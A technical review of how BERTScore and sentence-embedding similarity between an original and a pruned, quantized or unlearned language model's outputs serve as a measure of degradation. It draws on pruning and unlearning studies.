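# Semantic similarity between original and modified model outputs as a measure of degradation

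## How BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity compare two texts

Semantic similarity metrics score how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers developed them to grade machine translations and image captions, and to search large collections of sentences. More recently, some researchers have used them to test modified language models. They give the same prompts to the original and modified models, score how similar the two sets of answers are, and treat a low score as a sign of damage. The test requires few resources and no answer key, but the result is hard to interpret because a modified model's answers can differ from the original's either because they are worse or because they are just worded differently.

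*NIRVANA* (2025), a paper about a pruning method of the same name, prints outputs from Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion parameters, and from copies with 20% to 50% of the parameters removed. One prompt was "Who lives in the Imperial Palace in Tokyo?" The original model answered that the palace is the primary residence of the Emperor of Japan, that it is in the Chiyoda District, that "the current Emperor, Akihito, and his family" live there, and that it opens for public tours on certain days. A copy with 20% removed, which was then trained further to repair the damage, answered that the Emperor of Japan lives there and added that he is the head of the Imperial Family, a symbol of the nation and a figurehead with no powers. A copy with 50% removed and no repair training produced "a big, fat, fat, fat" and continued in the same way.

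The last copy is obviously broken, but the 20% copy is harder to judge. It answers the question, arguably more directly than the original does, but it leaves out the district and the tours and adds the constitution. An exact string comparison would count it as a total mismatch, and a count of shared phrases would score it only slightly higher. A useful metric should score it between a total mismatch and a perfect match, and should do so for hundreds of prompts without a person reading them.

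Pruning, quantization, unlearning and knowledge editing all raise this problem. Pruning removes single weights or whole neurons and attention heads. Quantization keeps every part of the network but stores its numbers less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. Unlearning tries to remove one skill or body of knowledge from a model, and knowledge editing changes weights so that the model gives a different answer on a chosen point. These categories overlap. People have used pruning to make models unlearn, and in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) an AI agent both pruned a 1.5-billion-parameter model and edited selected weights.

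Comparing outputs is better than measuring how much of the network changed, because where and how much someone cut tells you little about what the model will now do. In *Scalpel and Brush*, two pruning runs pruned almost entirely different neurons, one mostly from the last layers and the other mostly from the first, with only 86 in common. On one of the test tasks, both pruned models still got 84–86% of problems right, against 88% for the original.

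*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tracked questions that a model could answer before pruning, both in its own words and by picking from a list of options. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still picked it correctly. A multiple-choice benchmark would have missed this damage, which is a reason to examine free-form text.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026), the pruning study closest to this subject, measures how much pruning changed the answers of models specialized for mathematics and code. It uses BERTScore to compare answers to 200 reading-comprehension questions and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings to compare answers to 200 everyday-conversation prompts, then averages the two scores.

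### Tokens, embeddings and cosine similarity

Both metrics start by turning text into numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then assigns each token an embedding, which is a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) that represents the token's meaning. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, produces contextual embeddings, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

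To compare two vectors, both metrics use the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the products cancel and the cosine is 0. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it, because dividing by the lengths removes their effect.

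BERTScore applies this formula to pairs of token vectors, one from each text, whereas sentence-embedding similarity first reduces each text to a single vector and then compares those two vectors.

### BERTScore

Before BERTScore, the usual way to grade a translation was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the candidate (the text under evaluation) shares with a reference (the text that serves as the standard). BLEU handles paraphrase poorly. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example in *BERTScore* with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares two opening words with the reference and the second shares only "cars", even though the second is much closer in meaning. When measuring degradation, the original model's output is the reference and the modified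 model's output is the candidate.

BERTScore runs both texts through BERT or a related model and takes the token vectors from one of the inner layers. Middle-to-late layers agree best with human judgment, and Zhang and colleagues chose layer 17 for the 24-layer model RoBERTa-large. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. It matches tokens greedily, pairing each one with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been matched.

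Averaging the best matches over the reference tokens gives recall, which falls when the candidate leaves something out. Averaging them over the candidate tokens gives precision, which falls when the candidate adds something. F1 combines the two. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between reference token $i$ and candidate token $j$, with $m$ tokens in the reference and $n$ in the candidate:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

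A toy case with two reference tokens and three candidate tokens:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Candidate token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Recall is the average of the largest number in each row, (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Precision is the average of the largest number in each column, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.767. F1 is 2 × 0.767 × 0.85 / (0.767 + 0.85), or 0.806. Precision is lower than recall because the third candidate token matches no reference token well. In the Tokyo example, the missing public tours would lower recall, and the added remark about a figurehead would lower precision.

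Greedy matching allows many tokens to share a partner, which matters more for comparing models than it did for grading translations, because badly pruned models often get stuck repeating a phrase. If a pruned model writes "the Emperor of Japan" six times, all six copies can match the same four tokens in the original's answer. The copies will not match equally well, because the vectors depend on context, but the matching rule itself does not penalize repetition. Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter scheme that spreads the matches across the tokens of both texts, but it brought no consistent improvement on translations, where such loops are rare.

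BERTScore's F1 is also symmetric. Swapping the reference and the candidate swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so comparing a pruned model's output with the original's gives the same score whichever is treated as the reference. This is harmless when the reference is known to be good, but when it is just another model's output, F1 measures how far apart the two texts are without showing which is better.

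BERTScore has an optional weighting step. Common words such as "the" match easily and say little, so a user can weight each token by its inverse document frequency, or idf:

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\left[w \in x^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of reference texts, $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th, and the sum counts how many contain the token $w$. A token that occurs in every reference gets weight 0, and one that occurs in one reference out of a hundred gets about 4.6. Recall becomes a weighted average. If the second reference token in the toy case had three times the weight of the first, recall would fall from 0.85 to (0.9 + 3 × 0.8)/4, or 0.825. The weighting clearly helped on image captions, where content words convey most of the meaning. It made little difference on translations, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments.

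### Why raw scores bunch together, and baseline rescaling

A BERTScore can in theory fall anywhere from −1 to 1, but raw scores usually fall in a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the geometry of the embeddings causes this. The vectors that BERT-like models produce tend to point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated tokens have a fairly high cosine similarity. The matching rule must also raise scores, since it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and an answer of thirty tokens nearly always contains a reasonably close match.

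The developers acknowledge the consequence on the page of their software package, PyPI's *BERTScore*. With RoBERTa models the metric ranks examples correctly, but the scores of good and bad examples are "very similar". Their remedy is baseline rescaling. For each language and embedding model, they paired up random sentences from the web, a million pairs in all, and averaged the BERTScores of these unrelated pairs. Call that average $b$. The rescaled score is

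$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

so that unrelated text lands around 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. With an illustrative $b$ of 0.6, the toy F1 of 0.806 becomes 0.206/0.4, or about 0.52. A pair that matches worse than the average random pair comes out below zero.

Real baselines can be well above 0.6. The usage example in PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score* has a raw F1 of 0.959, which rescaling lowers to 0.759. Solving the formula for $b$ gives about 0.83, which is the raw score for two unrelated English sentences.

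*NIRVANA* reports BERTScores of 0.859, 0.867 and 0.873 for its sample answers from three pruning methods. If these are raw scores from the same RoBERTa model, as their size suggests, they rescale to roughly 0.16, 0.21 and 0.25. The rescaled scores show a visible gap between the methods, and all three are much closer to the score for random pairs than to the score for a match. Many of the sample answers are loops or off-topic rambling, so the rescaled scores fit them far better than the raw scores, which look excellent and practically identical.

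The baseline also depends on the embedding model, so raw scores from different models are not on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues report a raw F1 of 0.867 for a system translating into German and 0.943 for one translating into English. After rescaling, the scores are 0.656 and 0.664, so most of the raw difference came from using different embedding models for German and English text.

Rescaling is linear, so it cannot change which of two systems scores higher. It adds no information and is meant only to make the numbers easier to read. It does matter when someone averages the score with another one, as Siam and colleagues do. They used the rescaled version, with a standard BERT as the embedding model.

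### Sentence-BERT

BERT can score the similarity of two sentences, but only by processing them together, so every pair needs its own pass through the network. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million passes. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) estimate that this would take 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Their method processes each sentence once, stores one vector for it, and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which reduces the search to about five seconds.

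Averaging BERT's token vectors, the obvious way to get one vector per sentence, works badly. Reimers and Gurevych tested it on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and measured how well the ranking by cosine matched the ranking by human rating, with 100 as perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.8, while averaged vectors from GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word, scored 61.3. BERT's vectors evidently hold a lot of information about meaning, but not in a form that plain cosine similarity can measure.

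So they trained BERT further, in a paired design known as a siamese network. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each read one sentence. A pooling step, by default a plain average over the tokens, turns each output into a single vector, $u$ for one sentence and $v$ for the other. A small classifier then sees $u$, $v$ and the entry-by-entry difference $|u-v|$:

$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_t\,(u, v, |u-v|)\right)$$

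The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It was trained on about a million labeled sentence pairs, 570,000 from SNLI and 430,000 from MultiNLI. The difference term, which pushes the vectors of similar sentences together and those of dissimilar ones apart, proved important. Agreement with human ratings on a development set was 80.8 with it and 66.0 without it. After training, the classifier is discarded and only the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is used. On the seven collections, the score rose from 54.8 to 74.9.

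Later models in the family still represent each text as a single vector but are trained on different data. Siam and colleagues used *all-mpnet-base-v2*, whose vectors contain 768 numbers. Its Hugging Face model card lists over a billion training pairs. The model is trained to identify the other half of a pair among randomly chosen decoys.

About 62% of those training pairs come from Reddit comments, and others match questions with their answers or titles with abstracts. An answer is related to its question but does not mean the same thing, so a model trained on these pairs should place texts close together when they are about the same thing, even if they disagree. By default, the model also ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces. If a modified model's output starts well but falls into a loop after that point, the score will not reflect the loop.

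Compressing a text into one vector also loses detail. Sentence-BERT averages each text's token embeddings before comparing the texts, so a cosine of 0.8 doesn't show whether a name changed, a sentence was dropped or the tone shifted. BERTScore compares individual tokens and then averages the match scores. A user can therefore check the table of matches for tokens with no close match, give rare tokens more weight, or measure omissions and additions separately.

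Reimers and Gurevych found this limitation when they tested Sentence-BERT on arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. On topics from the training data, Sentence-BERT nearly equalled a BERT that reads both texts together (74.1 against 74.8). On a topic absent from training, it scored 50.7 against 57.2. They attribute the gap to joint reading, which allows a word-by-word comparison, whereas Sentence-BERT must place each argument correctly in the vector space without having seen the other. The joint-reading BERT is a trained model, not BERTScore, so the result does not show that BERTScore would have done better, but it does show that reducing each text to a single vector can hurt performance on text from dialogue.

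### What the human judgments covered

Both metrics agreed well with human judgments on the material their developers tested. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning, using human-written references and human quality ratings. At the system level, agreement was close to perfect in many language pairs. For German to English, the correlation with human ratings was 0.999 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.971 for BLEU.

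BERTScore agrees less closely with human raters on single sentences. Agreement here is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the metric and the raters put the sentences in the same order and 0 means no relation. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.55 for German to English and 0.26 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.42 and 0.18 for BLEU. BERTScore is clearly the better metric, but its score for one sentence is still noisy. An average over 200 prompts should be steadier, but how much steadier depends on whether the errors cancel, which they don't if they are all in the same direction.

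Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 in general, but it did poorly on captions. Its correlation with human judgment was 0.32, compared with 0.89 for recall alone and slightly below zero for precision. The sample was small, with only twelve systems, but a good caption can apparently mention things that the reference caption omits, which lowers its precision. An answer to an open question can do the same. The tests did not cover question answering or chat, and separate evidence is needed on how the metric scores wrong answers.

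Sentence-BERT's main tests used pairs of short, mostly descriptive sentences, from sources such as captions, news and forums, that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The Sentence Transformers library distributes these models, and its *Pretrained Models* page lists all-mpnet-base-v2 as the best in quality of its general-purpose models. The page also warns that models high on the leaderboard "do not necessarily do well on your tasks".

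The larger difference between these tests and a comparison of two models is where the standard comes from. In the validation work, people supplied the standard, either by writing a reference translation or by rating the similarity of two human-written sentences. A translation that strays far from a competent translator's version is probably worse, but a text can also differ widely from a human reference without readers judging it worse. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's rewrites of biased Wikipedia sentences with rewrites by Wikipedia editors. The editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 removed, yet crowdworkers who did not know which version was which chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. The crowdworkers were not experts, and extra polishing may have swayed them.

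When the reference is a model's output, the inference loses its main support, because nobody has checked that the reference is right. In the palace answer, for example, the original Llama model named Akihito as emperor, although he abdicated in 2019 and Naruhito succeeded him. A modified model that corrects the name can only lower its similarity score, while a pruned copy that repeats the error keeps its score. The human ratings in *NIRVANA* have the same weakness, because the paper defines hallucination as content without grounding in the original model's distribution. By that definition the original can hardly hallucinate, and its answer about Akihito received a clean rating.

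## The view that distance from the original model's output measures degradation

For some purposes, nobody needs to check whether the original model's answers are correct. An engineer who compresses a chat model to save memory usually wants the smaller copy to behave as the larger one did, mistakes included. If the original names Akihito as the current emperor of Japan and the copy names Naruhito, the copy's answer is better, but compression has still changed the model's behavior. On this view, the goal is to preserve the original's behavior, so any distance from it is degradation by definition.

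Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Divergent Token Metrics*, where they proposed judging a compressed model by using the original's outputs "as a ground truth". For their main metric, the original model writes a continuation with greedy decoding, which means that it always chooses the most probable next token. The compressed model then reads the same text, and the score is the number of tokens before the first divergent token, where its top choice differs from the original's.

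They wanted this because the usual measures missed changes in generated text. Perplexity, for example, is lower the better a model predicts a fixed text. It barely changes when compression switches the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens, yet that single token can change the rest of the answer. Deiseroth and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in perplexity and still choose different tokens at every position. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, one 8-bit version matched the original for 36 tokens on average and another for 72, although the two had nearly equal perplexities (5.505 and 5.489) and benchmark averages (50.81 and 50.75).

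Those figures also show a weakness in the view. The version that diverged sooner had the higher benchmark average, slightly above even the original's 50.79. Either the benchmarks missed some damage or the model changed without getting worse, and we can't tell which by counting matching tokens.

Benchmarks can miss damage. As in *The Benchmark Illusion*, a Mistral model in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) kept most of its multiple-choice performance after losing eight attention or feed-forward layers, while its performance on writing tasks collapsed. Some researchers still compare generated text token by token. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B and a version stored at 5.7 bits per weight had different top choices at 124 of 6,531 positions (about 1.9%). But counting token differences gives a harmless synonym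 the same weight as a wrong digit. BERTScore and sentence embeddings should not penalize the synonym, so they are the more sensible measures of distance if meaning is what matters.

### The pruning study

Unlike the engineer, Siam and colleagues wanted to know whether a specialized model contains neurons that matter mainly for its specialty. They tested the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, two series of open-weight models from Alibaba. The target task was the model's specialty, mathematics or code. For comparison, they used reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversation as unrelated "distractor" tasks.

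To rank the neurons, they ran target and distractor prompts through each model and recorded the activation of every neuron in the feed-forward layers. They took absolute values and averaged them over the tokens of each prompt. A neuron's selectivity is the standardized difference between its average activation on the two kinds of prompt:

$$S_n = \frac{\bar{a}_n^{\,T} - \bar{a}_n^{\,D}}{\sigma_n}$$

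Here $\bar{a}_n^{\,T}$ is the average for neuron $n$ on target prompts, $\bar{a}_n^{\,D}$ is its average on distractor prompts, and $\sigma_n$ measures how widely its activations vary. The score is positive when the neuron is more active on mathematics or code and negative when it is more active on the distractor prompts.

The score reflects the difference between a neuron's average activity on the target task and on the distractors, so it can hide how active the neuron is overall. Siam and colleagues give the example of one neuron with averages of 0.1 on the target and 0.4 on the distractors, and another with 0.5 and 0.8. Both differences are −0.3, so the two can get the same score, although the second is five times as active on the target task and deleting it probably does more harm. The researchers think this is why even careful pruning eventually hurts performance on the target task.

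They then deleted neurons in three ways. Selective pruning removed the neurons with the lowest scores, which are the most distractor-oriented. Reverse pruning removed those with the highest scores, and random pruning ignored the scores. Selective pruning removed from 5% to 35% of the neurons, taking the same share from every layer. The neurons were physically deleted, so the model shrank. At 35%, the 7B model's memory use fell from 14.26 to 10.56 gigabytes.

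Performance on the target task was simple to measure, because a math problem has a right answer and a program either passes its tests or fails. For the distractor tasks, the researchers gave the original and pruned models the 200 conversation prompts and the 200 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. All the models used greedy decoding, so an unpruned model run twice on the same prompt should produce the same text, and any differences were probably due to pruning.

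They scored the pruned model's outputs against the original's with this formula:

$$\text{combined similarity} = \frac{\text{BERTScore}_{\text{question answering}} + \text{SBERT cosine}_{\text{dialogue}}}{2}$$

The formula averages BERTScore for the SQuAD answers with cosine similarity for the dialogue, so each answer is scored by only one metric. Without the subscripts, which Siam and colleagues put in the text below their version, the formula is easy to misread as applying both metrics to every answer and smoothing out their separate errors. If a wrong SQuAD answer gets a high BERTScore, the dialogue scores cannot correct it. Whether the two scores belong in one average at all is a further problem.

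### What the pruning did

| Scheme | Neurons removed | Target accuracy | Similarity to the original on distractor tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | Most distractor-oriented | Declines gradually, with much of it left at 35% | Lowest of the three |
| Random | Any | Below selective pruning | Higher than under selective pruning |
| Reverse | Most target-oriented | Near failure at about 5%, almost nothing at about 10% | Relatively stable |

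Removing the most target-oriented tenth of the neurons destroyed a model's specialty, whereas models that lost more than three times as many distractor-oriented neurons could still do some of the work. However, accuracy losses and failed generations rose sharply once selective pruning exceeded about 15–20%.

Many of those failures were endless repetition, which Siam and colleagues call traps. They let the models write up to 1,024 tokens and found traps in fewer than 1% of the original models' outputs. The rate rose with the share of neurons removed. In the milder type, the model reasons properly and gives a complete answer, but then repeats symbols or phrases until it reaches the token limit. The worse type begins before the model's reasoning has produced any result. The pruned 7B math model had more traps than the smaller one but also higher accuracy, because most of its traps were mild.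 Stopping generation after the boxed final answer fixed the mild traps.

The mild trap is a small example of the problem with similarity scores. On the target task, Siam and colleagues could distinguish a model that had lost the ability to solve a problem from one that had only lost the ability to stop, but a similarity score does not make this distinction. If a pruned model answers a SQuAD question correctly and then repeats a symbol several hundred times, its output is far from the original's, even though one line of code may fix the repetition.

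Even so, the distractor results came out as predicted. Selective pruning consistently changed the distractor outputs most. Reverse pruning left them relatively stable, even at the 10% level, where the same models could no longer do mathematics or write working code. Siam and colleagues conclude that task-specific neurons exist and that their selectivity score identifies them.

### Why the order of the schemes is enough

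This inference is stronger than it looks because it does not depend on what any particular similarity score means. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses fixed thresholds when it compares a model's answers to full and shortened prompts with the same two metrics. It treats answers with a BERTScore above 0.95 as essentially equivalent and those below 0.85 as meaningfully different. Such thresholds hold only for one embedding model and one scale. With a raw baseline of about 0.83, as in the software example from PyPI, a score of 0.85 is barely higher than the score for two unrelated sentences.

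Siam and colleagues need only the ranking of the three schemes. At a given pruning ratio, each scheme removes the same number of neurons from the same model, and the pruned models answer the same prompts and are scored with the same metric. If selectivity picks out the right neurons, selective pruning should do the least harm to the target task and the most to the distractors, and reverse pruning should do the opposite. Reverse pruning ruined the outputs on the target task but not on the distractors. If selectivity only picked out neurons that are important in general, reverse pruning would have ruined both.

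Psychologists have explained why a reversal like this is good evidence. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits an argument that Geoff Loftus published in 1978. Researchers can rarely measure what they care about, such as the amount of information in someone's memory. They measure something that rises and falls with it, such as the number of words recalled, without knowing the shape of the relationship. Many patterns in the data therefore depend on the choice of scale. On a 100 km trip, for example, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 if it is 60. The faster car still arrives first, whether we compare speeds or travel times. Likewise, a pattern in which two conditions swap places survives any change of scale that preserves order.

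The swap here involves two measures, accuracy for the target and similarity for the distractors, but the same reasoning applies to each separately. Selective pruning does better than reverse pruning on one and worse on the other under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Claims about the size of an effect do depend on the scale, so the similarity scores could not show, for example, that selective pruning does twice as much harm at 30% as at 15%, or that it hurts conversation more than mathematics.

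The argument assumes that a given loss of ability lowers similarity by about the same amount whichever neurons are removed. That could easily be false. Selective pruning removes the neurons most active on ordinary prose, and some of these may affect phrasing, length or tone more than content. If selective pruning reworded every answer but left most of them correct, while reverse pruning kept the wording but garbled a few names, similarity would wrongly rank selective pruning as more damaging.

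Some evidence suggests that disabling different neurons causes different kinds of failure. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, disabled small sets of neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Without the neurons most important for language tasks, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before. Without those most important for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. Similarity to the original model's output could well fall further in the first case, although the second failure is more serious for someone who wants a correct answer.

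Han, Andreas and colleagues tested for task-specific neurons by measuring accuracy, which avoids the problem with similarity. They took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they replaced the activations of the most important 0.1% of neurons and measured accuracy on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. They used much larger models and chose neurons differently, so these figures do not carry over to the Qwen models. But the results make it quite likely that Siam and colleagues are right about task-specific neurons, even if similarity is a weak measure of what the distractor tasks lost.

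Ranking modified models by their distance from the original is also more reliable when the differences are large. Deiseroth and colleagues pruned Llama 2 13B heavily in five ways. The version that matched the original longest, for 7.9 tokens, had the best benchmark average, 48.89, and the one that diverged soonest, after 3.5 tokens, had the worst, 41.67. With lighter changes, a longer match did not always go with a higher score. One quantized version of the 7B model matched the original for 205 tokens and averaged 50.13 on the benchmarks, while a version that diverged after 36 tokens averaged 50.81.

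Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Quantize by Drift*, found a similar limit in text-embedding models. They quantized five models in up to 176 ways each and measured how far the output vectors moved from the original's. Ranking the versions by this distance closely matched ranking them by search quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.911. The correlation was lower among the better half of the versions and lower still among the best quarter. Embedding models output vectors rather than prose, so the finding applies to pruned chat models only by analogy. It suggests that distance can rank two pruned models reliably when one has drifted much further than the other, but that a small gap between random and reverse pruning would mean little.

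### What Siam and colleagues did not measure

The most obvious gap is that Siam and colleagues did not measure correctness on SQuAD. They could have done so, because every SQuAD question comes with answers that people marked in the passage, and the models had already produced their outputs. They explain that their aim was "to quantify how much the pruned model's responses deviate from the original model". Similarity does measure that, but elsewhere they call the same quantity degradation and describe the result as distractor performance, which are stronger claims. Nobody knows how many of the 200 questions each pruned model got right, or how many were flips, where the original and the pruned model differ in correctness.

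An earlier study they cite, *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024), used a standard that did not come from the original model. Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned neurons selectively, to make models unlearn programming. They ranked each neuron by its importance for code divided by its importance for general text, then measured how often the pruned model correctly predicted the next token of real code and real text. In the largest model they tested from Meta's OPT series, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. Predicting the next token isn't the same as answering a question, but because the text already existed, a fall in accuracy can't be a mere difference in wording between two models.

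Siam and colleagues also did not check the quality of the original models' answers, and there is particular reason to doubt it for the math models. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed them, says they mainly support solving math problems and does not recommend them for other tasks, which would include small talk and reading comprehension. If a math model's replies to small talk were poor to begin with, a pruned copy's replies could differ greatly from them without losing anything of value. The Coder models are a safer choice because their developers mixed general text into the training data to keep up their general language ability. All three pruning schemes are compared with the same reference, so a poor one does not by itself favor any of them, but it does make it harder to treat distance from the original as a loss.

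Variation across prompts is also missing, and it can affect the order. Suppose one pruned model scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two prompts, for an average of 0.5, and another scores 0.6 on both. The second looks better, but if the usefulness of an answer grows with the square of its similarity, the averages become 0.41 and 0.36, and the first model is ahead. Models that sometimes fall into loops are likely to produce this mixture of intact and ruined answers. Since all the schemes were tested on the same 400 prompts, it would have helped to count the prompts on which the selectively pruned model was further from the original than the reverse-pruned one. A count of 350 would make the order hard to doubt, but with a count of 210, a few ruined outputs might be responsible for most of the difference in the averages.

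The published settings for BERTScore also omit which BERT model and which layer supplied the vectors. Another team could not reproduce the values from the description alone, although Siam and colleagues have released their scripts. With a different BERT model, a large gap between selective and reverse pruning would probably remain, but two schemes with similar scores could change order.

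## The view that output similarity is one check among several

Siam and colleagues relied on similarity alone for their distractor tasks. Researchers in machine unlearning also compare a model's outputs before and after the change, but they usually report the result alongside scores based on known correct answers. On this view, a fall in similarity is a reason to check the other scores but establishes little by itself.

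*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already learned all the answers, then made it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (the forget set) and remember the others (the retain set).

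This design removes much of the problem with the Tokyo example, where nobody had checked the original's answer. Here the original has learned the correct answers, so a retain-set answer that departs from the original's is usually wrong.

### Six measures

Yuan and colleagues say that most earlier unlearning studies judged outputs by ROUGE alone. They kept ROUGE and two probability-based measures, and added the last three measures in this table.

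| Measure | What it measures | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Share of the correct answer's words that the output contains in the same order | Correct answer |
| Answer probability | Average probability that the model gives to each token of the correct answer | Correct answer |
| Truth ratio | Probability of false variants of the answer, divided by the probability of a correct paraphrase | Correct and false answers |
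| Token entropy | Variety of the tokens in the output, which falls when the model repeats itself | None |
| Cosine similarity | Closeness in meaning of the outputs before and after unlearning | Original model's output |
| Entailment score | Share of questions on which a separate model judges that one text follows from the other | Correct answer |

All six run from 0 to 1. The truth ratio needs converting first, and on retained material the researchers report one minus the ratio, with a floor of zero. The cosine comes from a Sentence-BERT model, and they set negative values to zero:

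$$\mathrm{CS} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{u}_{\text{original}}, \mathbf{u}_{\text{modified}})\right)$$

The entailment score runs in opposite directions on the two sets. On the retain set, it tests whether the output follows from the correct answer, so any invented detail counts as a failure. On the forget set, it tests whether the correct answer follows from the output, which would mean the fact has leaked.

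An example from the same paper shows why one measure isn't enough. When asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, one modified model answered Paris, France, and then wrote "work" over and over. The answer key contains only the word "Paris", so the response gets a perfect ROUGE score of 1, but the repetition lowers its token entropy.

Another model was asked how many novels the fictitious Yevgeny Grimkov has published. Its output gave five, when the correct answer is nine, and then listed invented titles, some of them twice. Yuan and colleagues use this example to show that additions lower the cosine while ROUGE can stay high. ROUGE is about 0.88 here because seven of the eight words in the correct answer appear in the output in the right order. The cosine probably fell because of the list of titles, and might have stayed high despite the wrong number if the output had ended after "five".

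The third example comes from the forget set. The model gave the name of an author born in Kuwait City as Fatima Al-Sabah, but the correct name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The model's sentence is fluent, on topic and free of repetition. The entailment measure detects the error because the two names contradict each other.

### Two ways of combining the scores

Yuan and colleagues combine the measures into one score for usefulness on retained material and another for forgetting:

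$$\text{model utility} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i} \qquad \text{forget efficacy} = 1 - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} y_i$$

Model utility is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lowest values and is zero if any value is zero. On TOFU it covers 18 values $x_i$, which are the scores on all six measures for the retain set, questions about real authors and questions about world facts. Forget efficacy is one minus the arithmetic mean of five values $y_i$, which are the forget-set scores on every measure except token entropy.

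When scores are combined with a harmonic mean, a high cosine similarity cannot make up for a failure on another metric. One method's six scores on the retain set were 0.86, 0.81, 0.50, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.31. The 0.92 is the cosine similarity and the 0.31 is the entailment score. The six scores have an ordinary mean of 0.72 and a harmonic mean of 0.61. Leaving out the cosine similarity would lower the harmonic mean only to 0.58.

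### Where the cosine and the other measures disagree

The methods in the next table differ in how they train the model to respond to the forget set. Negative preference optimization lowers the probability of the original answers. Entropy maximization moves the model toward equal probability for all possible tokens. Refusal fine-tuning trains it to reply with phrases such as "I don't know", and direct preference optimization trains it to prefer such phrases to the correct answer. Each method also has a second training term meant to protect the retained material. The table shows scores on the retain set, and higher scores are better.

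| Method | Authors forgotten | ROUGE | Answer probability | Token entropy | Cosine similarity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 1% | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Entropy maximization | 1% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Negative preference optimization | 1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Negative preference optimization | 10% | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
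| Refusal fine-tuning | 1% | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Direct preference optimization | 5% | 0.01 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity is good at detecting refusals. In the last row, the model refused nearly every question it should have answered, and cosine, ROUGE and entailment scores all fell to almost zero. Token entropy had a perfect score, because a short refusal repeats hardly any words.

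After refusal fine-tuning, the cosine similarity fell to 0.55, yet the model still gave the tokens of the correct answers an average probability of 0.94. That probability overstates what the model would produce unaided, because the test supplies the earlier words of the correct answer before scoring each new one. Even so, it suggests that much of the fall in similarity came from the model declining questions it could still answer rather than from a loss of capability.

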